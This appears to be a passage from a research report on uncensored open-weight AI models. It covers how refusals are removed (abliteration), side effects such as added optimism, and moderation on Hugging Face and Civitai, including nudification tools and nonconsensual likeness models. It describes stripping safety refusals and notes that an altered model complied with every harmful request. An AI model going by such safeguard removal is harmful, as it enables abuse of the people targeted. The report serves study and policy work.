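A hub that wanted to reduce the supply of uncensored models could act against the people who make them or the people who copy them. Each original has an average of 2.4 repackaged copies, so removing only the original leaves about 70 per cent of the uploads in place.

Copying is far more concentrated than production. At least 1,055 accounts produced the originals in the 10a Labs survey, and 61 per cent of those accounts published only one. Three accounts made 4,205 of the 8,164 copies (2,905, 936 and 364). The table shows how many of the 11,635 originals and copies would remain if the hub removed different groups of uploads.

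| Uploads removed | Accounts affected | Uploads left | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| All originals | At least 1,055 | 8,164 | 70% |
| Copies by the three busiest accounts | 3 | 7,430 | 64% |
| Both | More than 1,000 | 3,959 | 34% |

Acting against three accounts would thus remove more uploads than acting against a thousand. But the originals would stay online, and anybody could copy them again. Producers also published about 338 new originals a month in the period up to March 2026, so they could replace all 3,471 in about ten months.

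The number of copies also varies widely around the average of 2.4. One producer's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies, or more than nine each on average, while the rest averaged fewer than two. Removing an original therefore makes it unavailable on the hub only if nobody has copied it, and removing a popular one leaves many copies behind.

Downloads may matter more than uploads, and the download figures complicate the case for concentrating on copies. The account with 2,905 copies was already the largest in Sokhansanj's census, with 21.5 per cent of recorded downloads, and the five leading accounts together had 60.6 per cent. Yet compressed models made up 47.5 per cent of the repositories and only 10.1 per cent of downloads. Sokhansanj inferred compression from labels rather than files, so these figures are rough. They still suggest that many copies are hardly used, and that a hub should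 check what people download before deciding what to remove.

Closing whole accounts would also remove models that are not uncensored. The repackager with 364 uncensored copies had published more than 26,000 models, most of them ordinary, so a hub would do better to remove the uncensored files individually. The account with 936 copies has already disappeared from Hugging Face, though 10a Labs does not say who removed it. Without that account, the survey's total falls to 7,228 copies, or about 2.1 per original. Some of the missing models are probably still available elsewhere, since Lin and colleagues found that 33 per cent of the uncensored models they identified on Hugging Face had spread to five other platforms.

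### Side effects and honest labels

Makers often advertise an altered model as the original without its refusals. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, tested whether anything else changes. He took two open-weight models, one from Google and one from Alibaba, and an altered version of each, both made by the same producer. Every model received the same analysts' notes on 60 Polish companies and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall in the coming week. Each model made every prediction five times, and the test covered 18 weeks, for a total of 21,600 predictions.

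No model refused any of these requests, so refusals cannot explain the differences between versions. The altered Google model predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the altered Alibaba model 7.4 points more often. Both also used fewer words of doubt when they had to criticise their own predictions. Stated confidence fell slightly for the Google model and rose clearly for the Alibaba model. None of the versions had any skill at predicting the market, so the extra optimism did not reflect better judgement.

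Fafuła works independently, and his draft covers two models, one producer and one task, so it cannot show that every alteration has the same effect. But he registered his prediction about optimism before he collected the data, and it held for both models. He also discarded a whole set of results and reran the test after discovering that one altered model came with an outdated formatting file that garbled its instructions, a fault an ordinary user would probably not have noticed.

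These results matter most to people who choose an uncensored model for harmless purposes. In the 10a Labs survey, 16 per cent of the GitHub applications process documents. A law firm might use an uncensored model to summarise disturbing evidence and then ask it how strong the case looks. If the optimism carries over to legal questions, which nobody has tested, the firm would get a more favourable answer than the original model would give, with no sign of the difference.

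An honest label for an uncensored model would therefore list the refusals that the maker tried to remove and warn that other judgements may have shifted. It would also include a comparison with the original model on ordinary decisions, because mathematics test scores would not reveal a change in optimism. A hobbyist who cannot run such a comparison can at least write that nobody has made one. The label also does not show that the file is safe. Faisal (2026) reported in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that an account had used two supposedly uncensored models as bait for malware.

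### Weidmann, Arditi and Flick

In November 2026 Stokel-Walker asked several people whether anyone should share uncensored models. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann develops a free program that removes a model's refusals, which he calls censorship. By early 2026 people were using it to make more than half of all new uncensored originals. He thinks removing refusals only "turns a model into an answering machine." He had earlier compared AI to a search engine, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026).

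Fafuła's results count against the claim that nothing else changes. The comparison with a search engine has a different weakness, because a search engine may return dangerous pages but does not praise the person who looked for them. In the same Michigan Public report, Hunter, a senior scientist at the terrorism research centre NCITE, described altered models whose replies cheerfully praised a user's idea of building a bomb, and he worried about the effect on someone with no other social contact. He also accepted that the police might use an altered model to simulate possible attacks.

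Weidmann says most of the demand comes from legitimate research (何, 2026, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*). The available figures are inconclusive. General chatbots are the largest group of applications on GitHub, at 37 per cent, which suggests that many people want to talk to a model that does not refuse. But researchers who use an altered model for an experiment have little reason to publish an application, so a count of applications would miss them.

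Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the possible benefits of removing safeguards do not outweigh the risks, and that makers lose all control once they release a model. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, agrees that the models help defenders investigate weaknesses. He accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he sees a large difference between that and handing the finished product to everybody. That difference grows as the original models improve. Stokel-Walker reports that GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12 per cent of Anthropic's trials, and that, with its safeguards removed, it complied with every harmful request in a separate test.

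Andrew Arditi, whose research helped to explain how models refuse requests, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn". He wants researchers to look for a middle way between models that developers control completely and models with almost no limits, so that people can customise a model without removing all its safeguards. This resembles Hartford's idea of building a model with the values its user wants, except that the user would start with a model that still refuses requests and remove only the refusals that get in the way.

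Flick's objection about losing control applies to such a model, but equally to the original open-weight model. If a novelist's version will describe a murder but still refuses to write ransomware, a criminal gains little from downloading it. To show this, the maker would have to test the remaining refusals. Perplexity's model card for R1 1776, the closest existing example, includes no such test.

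## Hugging Face's content policy and its enforcement

Hugging Face can remove the files and accounts of users who break its rules, whereas there is no penalty for ignoring the advice on a Dolphin model card. When GPT-4chan appeared in 2022, the company had no content policy that covered it. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) presented an updated policy with consent as its core value. Since then, journalists and researchers have repeatedly found models on the hub that seem to break it.

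### What the policy forbids

The current policy is dated 10 April 2025. ConductAtlas archived it on 22 August 2026 and had recorded no change by its last check on 21 October.

Hugging Face's content policy, as ConductAtlas reproduces it, forbids sexual content "used for harassment, bullying, or created without explicit consent", as well as nudity of minors and any sexual content involving them. It also forbids content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", and content that attempts to transmit or generate malicious code. Hugging Face can remove the material, disable access to it, or suspend or close the account. Users who disagree can complain to the company or go to a certified out-of-court dispute body.

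The company also reserves the right to moderate content that is not on the list as machine learning develops, with "consent as a core value", according to ConductAtlas. The 2023 announcement explained that consent covers what users see on the site and how other people represent their identities. This gives the company grounds to remove almost any model of a real person who has not agreed to it, but does not require it to do so.

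Hugging Face changed its terms after Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, raised concerns. The regulator had found Australians downloading models from hubs such as Hugging Face to make child sexual exploitation material, some of it showing real children. Before uploading anything, all account holders must now take appropriate steps to minimise the risk that others could use it to make such material or pro-terror material. eSafety announced the change in late 2025, although the policy is still dated April. If Hugging Face learns of a breach and does not act, the regulator can seek penalties of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars.

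### Designed for harm or only capable of it

Gorwa and Veale, who studied moderation on Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai, argue that AI systems are among the hardest things platforms have had to govern, because a model can both contain content and serve as an open-ended tool. A moderator can usually see what is wrong with a photograph by looking at it. A likeness model, however, stores a person's face only as numbers, so the moderator has to run it or trust its description to learn whose face it is. A general image editor is even harder to judge, because the same file can be used to restore a wedding photograph or to make a fake nude of a colleague.

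A rule against every model that could do harm would forbid far too much. Leonie Oehmig, who studies deepfake abuse at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, told WIRED that many image generators were trained on sexual images from the internet and can produce explicit pictures unless someone adds safeguards. Almost any capable language model can write a phishing email. Hugging Face's hacking rule therefore depends partly on what a model was designed to do, which leaves gaps.

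| What the policy forbids | Clear breach | Unclear case |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content created without explicit consent | A fake nude of a real person, posted as a sample image | A general image editor that will undress anyone |
| Content designed to gain unauthorised access | A model advertised for breaking into other people's systems | An uncensored chatbot that plans an attack when asked |
| Content that attempts to generate malicious code | A program that produces viruses | An uncensored coding assistant |

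An uncensored general model falls into the last column. As Stokel-Walker points out, removing its refusals does not show that the maker designed it for attacks. The wording on malicious code could apply more broadly because it does not mention design. But a model does not attempt anything until someone instructs it to, and a reading that covered every model that will write malware would also cover some unaltered models.

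The Australian clause is the exception because it concerns what other people could do with a file, whatever its maker intended. Someone who removes the refusals from an image or text generator plausibly increases the risk that the clause requires them to minimise. People could disagree about which steps are appropriate for a model marketed as refusing nothing, but keeping the refusals about children would be an obvious one.

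GitHub words its rule on synthetic media more broadly. It bans projects that are designed for, encourage, promote or suggest making sexual images of people without their consent, sexual material involving minors, or violent extremist propaganda. It considers, among other things, how a project is configured and marketed. A project designed for harmless uses still breaks the rule if its page recommends making such material.

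Both rules still depend heavily on evidence that the uploader controls. An uploader who wants to keep a forbidden model online can delete the incriminating sentence without changing the weights.

### Gates, tags and flags

Removal is Hugging Face's strongest measure, but it also has several milder ones. Any uploader can now switch on the gate that the company rushed out for GPT-4chan. Uploaders can also add a "Not For All Audiences" tag, which Hugging Face created to keep people from coming across violent or sexual material they had not asked for. Users can flag models, datasets or comments that they think break the rules. The company also says it monitors discussion boards and studies which models have the greatest potential for misuse.

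The tag produces a notice that visitors can click through. ConductAtlas describes it as a disclosure tool, not a verified access control, so a 14-year-old can click through as easily as an adult. The notice helps people avoid content they would rather not see, but it doesn't protect the people depicted in that content. Labels can even help abusers find tools. When researchers from the European non-profit AI Forensics searched the hub for demonstrations tagged as not safe for work, the results included tools for undressing people in photographs.

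Gating lets the uploader set the conditions for access, and the uploader may have made the model for abuse. A gate also keeps out people who might report the model. AI Forensics left gated and private pages out of its audit.

### Singing presidents and borrowed faces

In November 2023, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reported that the company had taken down several models that made the Chinese president sing. A co-founder removed one himself, saying that making models for "political purposes" broke the terms of the underlying software and that impersonating someone without consent broke Hugging Face's own terms. Both reasons applied equally to models that made Joe Biden sing, but those stayed up.

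China had recently blocked Hugging Face, a move the company called "regrettable", so 404 Media asked whether it was enforcing its rules selectively in Xi's favour. The timing is suggestive, but someone may simply have reported the Xi models and not the Biden ones. The episode also shows that consent is an awkward test for satire, since few politicians agree to be mocked and a hub that required their permission would lose much legitimate parody.

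404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported in July 2025 that users had moved models of real people to Hugging Face after Civitai banned such models. Most depicted female celebrities. The uploaders gave the models names such as "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name found nothing. Users looked them up on a separate website instead.

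404 Media found the models using a list from two researchers at the University of Zurich, Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic. For each deleted model, the list gave its name, its old address and its hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, so that identical copies have the same hash. Hugging Face could in principle have checked new uploads against these hashes. The check would have missed any file altered even slightly, but it would not have required anyone to judge what a model was for.

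It was less clear whether all 5,000 models broke the rules. 404 Media noted that the policy does not expressly forbid models of real people, and that such models make sexual images only if someone uses them to do so. Two of the models depicted Vladimir Putin, and people might well have wanted those for mockery. Hugging Face did not answer questions about its plans for the 5,000 models.

*Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, published later that month in Transformer, an online magazine about AI, reported much clearer cases. It found dozens of models labeled in their file names as being for pornographic images of particular celebrities. One, for sexual images of an actress made to look like a teenager, had been on the site for almost five months.

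Transformer sent Hugging Face the address of every model it had reviewed. By 24 July the company had removed some of them, but several others were still available, including a video model whose description referred to the actress's appearance in a film released when she was 15. The most prolific uploaders kept their accounts. Brigitte Tousignant, its head of communications, said that the team was "always working on identifying content that goes against our guidelines" and asked people to report anything they found. She did not respond when Transformer asked whether the company was looking for such models itself.

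### Image editors that undress people

A year later the problem had spread from celebrities to politicians. In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported on tools for making fake nudes of that official, sitting members of Congress and a senior American judge. Benjamin Shultz of the American Sunlight Project told WIRED that dozens of models still named real people, but their sample pictures now tended to show bare shoulders instead of nudity. He suspected the uploaders had realised what might attract a moderator.

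The most thorough investigation concerned Spaces, small applications that visitors use in a browser. Hugging Face hosts them and provides free computing power for many, so it can switch them off.

*Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a study by AI Forensics, examined Spaces in three ways. The researchers first collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of task and used a language model to read the code of those that produce images or video. Only 3 per cent of the Spaces checked the pictures they made, and none checked the user's request or uploaded photograph. The audit covered only code that the Spaces' developers had written, so it would have missed a safeguard inside the image model itself.

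The researchers ran a second test to check that possibility. They gave each of the nine models behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman, with one plain request to make her topless. Seven of the models did so. Most of the models' pages described them as general editors, so a moderator reading those pages would have found nothing to object to.

AI Forensics then set up its own image-editing Spaces to learn what people ask for. The Spaces answered every request with an error message instead of an image. In a week they received 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. A language model sorted the requests, and people checked a sample.

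| Type of request | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all requests | 789 |
| Undressing or otherwise sexualising the person in the picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| Targeting a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |
| Showing a recognisable public figure | 3.6% of all requests | 39 |

Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73 per cent a lower bound because they did not advertise their Spaces for sexual use, but the true share could be lower. People who wanted a background removed could use any of the established tools, while someone looking for a tool to undress people in photographs may have tried every new one. To protect users' privacy, the researchers recorded no accounts or internet addresses, so they could not tell how many people sent the requests. Someone who met an error message may have tried several wordings. It was also unclear how many of the photographs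 showed real people. Even if the true share of sexual requests were half as large, it would be hard to call them a rare misuse of an editing tool.

AI Forensics told Hugging Face about its findings before publishing them. WIRED reported that the company did not respond to numerous questions about moderation. Some pages promoting undressing services disappeared after WIRED got in touch, but the magazine could not establish whether its questions were the reason.

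Senator Margaret Hassan, citing WIRED's coverage, described two answers from Hugging Face in a letter on the website of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). The company had reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers adopt, and said it was working on the problem. It had also reportedly said that it could not technically filter requests or scan pictures across the whole platform. Hassan asked whether it had ever tried, how many such tools it had removed, and how a victim could report one. She asked for a reply by 20 August.

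Bouchaud had told WIRED the opposite, that the company could easily filter what goes into and comes out of a Space. The company's position has some basis, since developers write the code for their own Spaces and there may be no single point through which every request passes. Testing the Spaces themselves is another option. On 5 August, AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) added news of a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can make such images. The researchers ran it on Hugging Face and found Spaces that could. This shows that the company could find these tools without waiting for a complaint, though it does not refute the claim about filtering.

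Screening Spaces in this way would also hinder research very little. A scientist who studies how image models produce nudity could still download the weights and run them in a laboratory. Screening would mainly block people who want a result in the browser with no effort, and they probably made most of the abusive requests in the experiment. Some artists who make consensual nudes would also lose a convenient tool, unless the company allowed exceptions.

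*Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that France's High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, the police reporting service Pharos and the media regulator Arcom. The Commission told MLex that it was examining them. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) relays the argument that Europe's planned ban on undressing apps would miss tools like these, which do not need to be apps. However, the text that the European Parliament approved also covers systems without reasonable safeguards, so its effect will depend largely on whom the authorities hold responsible for a Space.

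### One hacking model removed

Until autumn 2026, the reported removals mostly concerned images and voices. In early October, Hugging Face took down an altered language model whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. Stokel-Walker reported in November that the uploader still offered another altered version of the same original model. Its name did not mention cyber operations, and users had to accept conditions before downloading the files.

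If Hugging Face removed the model because of its name, it penalised the publisher for an honest label. Other publishers who saw this case would then disclose less about what their models are for, although the checklist for uncensored models calls for that disclosure.

But the name cannot be the whole explanation, because Stokel-Walker found other models on the hub that openly advertised themselves for offensive hacking. The makers of one said they had tested it by generating working ransomware and keyloggers (programs that secretly record what someone types). That comes close to the policy's description of forbidden content. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one such model and left the others.

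"Offensive" is also a standard term in computer security, where companies hire testers to break into their networks and report the weaknesses. The policy forbids only unauthorised access, so the label alone does not prove that the uploader violated it. A moderator could ask the uploader to state a purpose and provide evidence of responsible use, but nothing reported about the October removal suggests that anyone did.

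### Three explanations for the gaps

Unclear rules explain some of Hugging Face's enforcement record. The policy does not say whether a general image editor violates it by being able to undress people, or whether a likeness model needs the subject's permission when its page contains nothing sexual. Reasonable moderators could disagree about either question. There is little room for disagreement about a file whose name indicates pornography of a particular actress, yet several such files stayed up after Transformer sent Hugging Face the links.

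Hugging Face is large enough that a shortage of moderators is plausible. Bouchaud and Semenzin report that it hosted more than 2.9 million models and 1.5 million Spaces in July 2026. Reviewing each model for ten minutes would take about 480,000 hours, or a year's work for some 270 full-time staff, and users would upload many more models during that time.

Enforcement does not require checking everything on the hub. One person spending ten minutes on each of the nearly 500 Spaces in the AI Forensics audit would need about 83 hours, or roughly two working weeks. The nine models the researchers tested powered some of the most visible editing tools on the hub. A small team might easily miss an obscure file called "Test model", but a lack of staff does not explain why nobody had tried the most prominent image editors.

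The third explanation, reliance on outside reports, fits more of the evidence. In its 2023 announcement, the company said it would encourage users and model owners to settle conflicts themselves, "intervening only when necessary". In 2025 Tousignant asked the public to send in examples, and the company removed models after journalists did so. The Australian rule may reinforce this habit because the duty to enforce begins when the company becomes aware of a breach, so it would have to act on every additional breach it found by looking harder.

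Reports work fairly well for a public page with an explicit title, but badly for Spaces, where only the person who requested a picture receives it. The woman in the photograph does not know the picture exists, and the person who made it has no reason to report it. Only 3.6 per cent of the requests in the experiment showed recognisable public figures, so journalists who search for famous names would miss nearly all the victims.

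These explanations call for different remedies. If the rules are unclear, Hugging Face needs to publish a few decisions so that uploaders can see why one model was removed and another stayed. If it has too few staff, it needs more money for moderation, or automatic tests that start with the most popular tools. If it relies on reports, it needs to search for violations itself. None of the three explanations fully accounts for the models that stayed online after the company had their exact addresses. Hassan's letter quotes an AI Forensics researcher who suspected a lack of either "the means or will to moderate", but outsiders cannot tell which was lacking without an explanation from Hugging Face.

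The enforcement that did happen probably had modest effects. Removing a model stops new downloads from that page, but copies of a popular one usually survive elsewhere on the hub. Removing only some copies of a likeness model may still spare some victims, because many users will not search for the others. There is no sign that any of these removals stopped research. A ban on all uncensored models would be more likely to, because security researchers and people who study refusals use them too.

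### What Nvidia's purchase changes

On 3 September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. It promised to keep the hub open to every model builder and said its engineers could help improve safety and model evaluation, among other things. *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal* (Taha, 2026) also reports Nvidia's promise that developers will not have to use its hardware. The announcement does not mention the content policy, moderators or undressing tools.

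According to ConductAtlas' archive, the policy did not change in the weeks that followed. The October removal came after the announcement, but nothing connects the two. Nvidia could easily pay for more moderators and a tool like the AI Forensics prototype, so a lack of money will be a weaker excuse once it owns the hub. It is also the largest contributor of open models to Hugging Face, with more than 500, and would have to apply the rules to its own uploads as well as everyone else's.

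## Civitai and image models of real people

Many of the likeness models that reporters found on Hugging Face in 2025 came from Civitai, a website where people share models for generating images. Civitai opened in November 2022 and works partly like a social network, where users post pictures, follow trends and reward one another's models. Until May 2025, it allowed models of real people but prohibited sexual images of them.

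### A rule about pictures

Most likeness models are LoRAs, small add-on files that can generate pictures of a person only when loaded alongside a complete image model, called a checkpoint. Some checkpoints specialise in pornography, so a user could download an actress's likeness from one page and a pornographic checkpoint from another, and combine them on their own computer.

Civitai's policy prohibited "portraying people in any mature or suggestive context", and people could ask the site to remove their likeness. But *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) points out that the rule covered only what visitors saw on the site, such as sample images. A model with a modest portrait on its page complied even if its maker wrote that the training pictures were explicit, which at least one maker did.

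Civitai ran an image generator for visitors on its own servers, the only place it could keep real people's likenesses out of pornography. After an investigation by 404 Media, it blocked prompts that combined celebrities' names with sexual terms. The filter had no effect on models that people had downloaded.

The site also encouraged people to make more of these models. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* describes a feature that let users offer bounties, paid in a virtual currency called Buzz, for models they wanted. At least one bounty was for a model of a private person with no significant public presence online. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) found in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* that some bounties were for sexually explicit deepfakes, which Civitai's policies prohibited.

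Tips were a weaker incentive. Hawkins and colleagues found that likeness models had earned almost 1.5 million Buzz in tips, worth about $1,500, or roughly four cents per model. Status may have mattered more, since Civitai ranked the most successful makers on a celebrity leaderboard.

### Two counts of likeness models

Two studies counted the models shortly before the ban. *Deepfakes on Demand*, from an Oxford team, searched for a tag that uploaders add themselves. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) used a flag in Civitai's records.

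| | Hawkins and colleagues | Wagner and Cetinic |
|---|---|---|
| What they counted | Models tagged "Celebrity" | Add-on files flagged "person of interest" |
| Data up to | December 2024 | January 2025 |
| Likeness models | 34,439 | 33,804 |
| Downloads of those models | 14.9 million | No total given |
| Share depicting women | 96% of 2,083 models labelled by hand | No share given |

The two totals are close even though the methods differ, so the scale is fairly certain. Wagner and Cetinic's figure is about 15 per cent of all add-on files on the site.

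To estimate the share of women, Hawkins and colleagues read the names and descriptions of 15,349 Stable Diffusion and Flux models, two popular families, on Civitai and Hugging Face. They judged 2,083 to be likeness models. Those depicting women also had 98 per cent of the downloads on each site. The sample excluded models with very few downloads, so it reflects what people use better than what they upload.

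Neither study shows how many of the models people used for pornography. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, and relied on what uploaders wrote. Uploaders had tagged 14.5 per cent of the "Celebrity" models "sexy" and only 0.2 per cent "nude", but they had good reason to avoid the "nude" tag.

Wagner and Cetinic also tried to identify the people the models depicted. They gave each model's name and tags to three language models, and kept an answer only if at least two agreed on the person's name and country and all three agreed on their gender. This identified 8,243 people. Actors were the largest group among both women and men, followed by performers in pornography among women and public figures among men.

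This method can only recognise people with a public record, so it misses the victims least able to defend themselves. The Oxford team found a model of one person with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Some uploaders said 20 photographs were enough to make a likeness model, and many people who are not famous have posted more than that.

### What Civitai promised about children

Civitai had already made a public pledge on a narrower problem in April 2024, when it signed the Safety by Design principles. These commit AI companies to preventing the creation and spread of AI-generated child abuse images. Thorn, a non-profit that builds technology against child sexual abuse, wrote them with All Tech Is Human, an organisation concerned with technology's effects on society. *All Tech Is Human Partners with Thorn and Leading Tech Companies* (Polgar, 2024) lists ten original signatories, including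 OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, as well as Meta, Mistral AI and Stability AI, which release open-weight models. The image-generation company Invoke joined later. Hugging Face is not among the 11 companies that Thorn (2025) lists.

The signatories promised to keep abuse material out of their training data and to test whether their models could produce it. Companies that host other people's models promised to minimise how many of those models generate such images, and to remove tools for undressing children in photographs. They also agreed to report their progress, and Civitai promised to do so every three months.

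The first annual report, Portnoff and Simpson (2025), in *Safety by Design*, covers the year to April 2025.

| Promise | What Civitai said it had done | What it had not done |
|---|---|---|
| Stop abuse on its own image generator | Detected 338,292 prompts that broke its child-safety rules and reported 191 abuse images to the authorities' clearing house | No gap listed |
| Keep out models that produce abuse images | Removed 258 models built for the purpose and blocked 380 attempts to upload one | Test new models before hosting them, or test those already on the site |
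| Remove undressing tools | Banned them and removed 19 | Find and remove them consistently |
| Get model makers to consider child safety | Required uploads to comply with its terms | Add a child-safety section to model pages |

Civitai did more where it controlled the computers than where it only distributed files. It said it lacked the hardware to test every model, which would require running each one with many prompts and checking the images. Testing also faces a legal obstacle. Meta told Thorn that American law forbids creating child abuse images even to test a safety system, so a law-abiding company cannot directly test whether a model will produce them. This restriction on legitimate research comes from criminal law rather than from the pledge.

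These figures need caution because Thorn did not audit them. In October 2024 Civitai reported that it had blocked more than 400 uploads of models built for abuse images, but the total since signing was 380 in the later annual report. A running total cannot fall, so either one figure was wrong or Civitai had changed what it counted. Civitai also reported no new progress between July and October 2024, citing other priorities, and faced no penalty under the pledge.

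The reports can also make candid companies look worse than secretive ones. Portnoff and Simpson list unfinished promises only for companies that agreed to have their progress analysed. Mistral AI agreed, and is listed as not having added child-safety information to its model cards. Stability AI and Microsoft referred readers to their own reports instead, so no unfinished promises are listed for them.

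Outside evidence on Civitai's enforcement is mixed. Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to produce photorealistic minors, and thought Civitai enforced its rule against them well. Wagner and Cetinic examined the model files, many of which still contained captions from their training images. About 5.6 per cent of the popular models with readable captions included terms that usually refer to sexualised depictions of minors, which a check of names and descriptions would miss. Software trained on an anime website often writes these captions automatically, so a term does not prove what the maker intended.

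Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), an article published with the annual report, calls model hubs and search engines "untapped chokepoints" because they do not consistently evaluate uploads or hide abusive tools. It also asks developers to give open-weight models the same safeguards as closed ones. However, the pledge covered only children, so Civitai could have kept every promise in it and still hosted tens of thousands of models depicting women without their consent.

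### How payment companies forced a ban

Civitai sold Buzz for real money, so it needed payment processors. 404 Media reported that Stripe had filled this role for a time, although its rules excluded adult content. In 2025 payment companies demanded changes. According to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*, Civitai first banned depictions of incest, self-harm and certain fetishes. It also stopped people from earning money from models of real people and made those models harder to find.

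On 22 May Civitai banned all images of real people, famous or not, however innocent the image. The ban included fan art of a film character if the character looked like the actor. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) said the site had to make the change that week to continue talks with specialist payment companies.

The announcement also cited the Take It Down Act, an American law signed that week, and the European Union's AI Act. Neither law required a site to delete a model that made clothed images of an actress. The payment companies' deadline explains the timing much better. Civitai's old policy already recognised a right to one's own likeness, but the site acted on it only when its income was at stake. Civitai said it might bring likeness models back if it could verify consent.

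Many of Civitai's users moved their models to a competitor, Tensor.Art, but payment companies could put pressure on that site too. In July, 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that Tensor.Art was "temporarily" restricting pornography and celebrity models for the same reason. A few payment companies serve most of the businesses that users might move to, so their rules can affect many more sites than a single hub's policy.

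That reach is also a concern. Payment companies do not have to listen to the people affected, and they may refuse a whole category of business rather than only the abuse within it. Stripe also cut off WishTender, a gift-list site popular with sex workers, although the site did not allow nudity. Civitai's ban on likenesses affected satirists, fans and actors who might have agreed to be depicted.

Payment companies have little influence over people who give files away. The archived models on Hugging Face were free to download, so the companies had no sales to block.

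### What moved and what disappeared

Civitai's users started saving models in early May, when the first restrictions suggested that more would follow. They organised on the chat service Discord, where hundreds of people were still finding and sharing deleted models in July. Some passed around a program that copied models to Hugging Face in batches.

404 Media reported that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 likeness models, so the roughly 5,000 that appeared on Hugging Face within two months were about a tenth of those deleted. The share that survived was at least that large, because people were still uploading models and others had copies on their own computers or other sites. The number of models that disappeared altogether is unknown.

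A tenth of the models could account for much more than a tenth of their use. In the Oxford data, the 100 most popular likeness models made up 0.3 per cent of the total but 9.6 per cent of the downloads. If the archivists saved popular models first, any they missed were mostly files few people wanted. Losing those files would still help a little-known woman if the only model of her was among them.

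When Civitai announced the ban, Maiberg (2025) predicted in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* that it would significantly hamper the making of nonconsensual AI pornography, at least for a time. It probably did reduce casual use. Before the ban, a visitor could type an actress's name into Civitai and find a model with sample pictures. The copies on Hugging Face had disguised names, so only people who knew about the archive were likely to find them. The ban also removed the bounties and the leaderboard, which had encouraged users to make new likeness models. Users had added almost 2,400 of these models in December 2024 alone.

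It could not affect the files that people had already downloaded 14.9 million times. A drop in likeness models also does not necessarily mean fewer fake nudes, because people can switch to general image editors that need only a photograph of the person.

So far, the evidence shows that many files moved, but not how many users did. Several kinds of data would help to separate a reduction from displacement:

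- Downloads of the same files before and after the ban. Hugging Face could match exact copies by their hashes and compare their downloads with Civitai's earlier figures.
- The number of new likeness models each month across all the main sites. If it stayed near 2,400, the makers had only moved.
- The number of new fake images on the sites that publish them, and of reports from victims. These are closest to the harm itself, although reports also rise when reporting becomes easier.

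Any gaps in the archive would also offer a natural experiment. Researchers could compare pairs of women whose models had been about equally popular on Civitai, where the archivists saved only one of the two models. If new fake images became rarer only for the woman whose model was lost, deleting models works. If they became rarer for both women, the inconvenience of finding an archived copy may be enough to deter people. If they stayed as common for both, people had probably switched to private copies or other tools.

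The ban made likeness models harder to study. Outsiders had been able to count them using Civitai's tags, but the disguised copies on Hugging Face were found only because Wagner and Cetinic had already recorded the originals. The ban did little harm to other research. Neither team needed to generate images of real people, and scientists can study image models without using the likeness of anyone who has not consented.

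### Laws on the image and laws on the tool

When Civitai announced its ban, most laws on sexual deepfakes dealt with people who shared them. Transformer noted in July 2025 that neither the United States nor the United Kingdom had explicitly banned distributing tools for making them. Legislators, mainly in Europe, have since paid more attention to the tools.

| Measure | What it covers | Image or tool? |
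|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act, 2025 | Publishing intimate images without consent, including fakes, or threatening to. Since May 2026, platforms must remove a reported image within 48 hours | Image |
| UK Online Safety Act, 2023 | Sharing intimate images without consent, including fakes | Image |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act, 2025 | Creating a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or asking someone else to | Image |
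| UK Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025 | Making, possessing or supplying a generator designed for child abuse images. The government later promised a ban on undressing tools too | Tool |
| EU directive on violence against women, 2024 | Making and publishing fake sexual images without consent. Member states have until June 2027 to pass their own laws | Image |
| EU ban on undressing apps, in the text approved by the European Parliament | Systems for making such images, including those without reasonable safeguards | Tool |

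The Take It Down Act would apply to someone who posted a fake nude as the sample image for a model. On its plain wording, it does not apply to the model, because a model is not an intimate picture. The uploader can therefore comply with the Act by choosing a sample image that shows the person clothed, as was also possible under Civitai's old policy.

The British offence of creating an image is broader because it also covers someone who keeps the image to themselves. But the police have to learn that the image exists, and a person who makes one on a home computer leaves little for anyone to report. An offence of supplying the tool is easier to investigate because a distributor has to make the file available to others.

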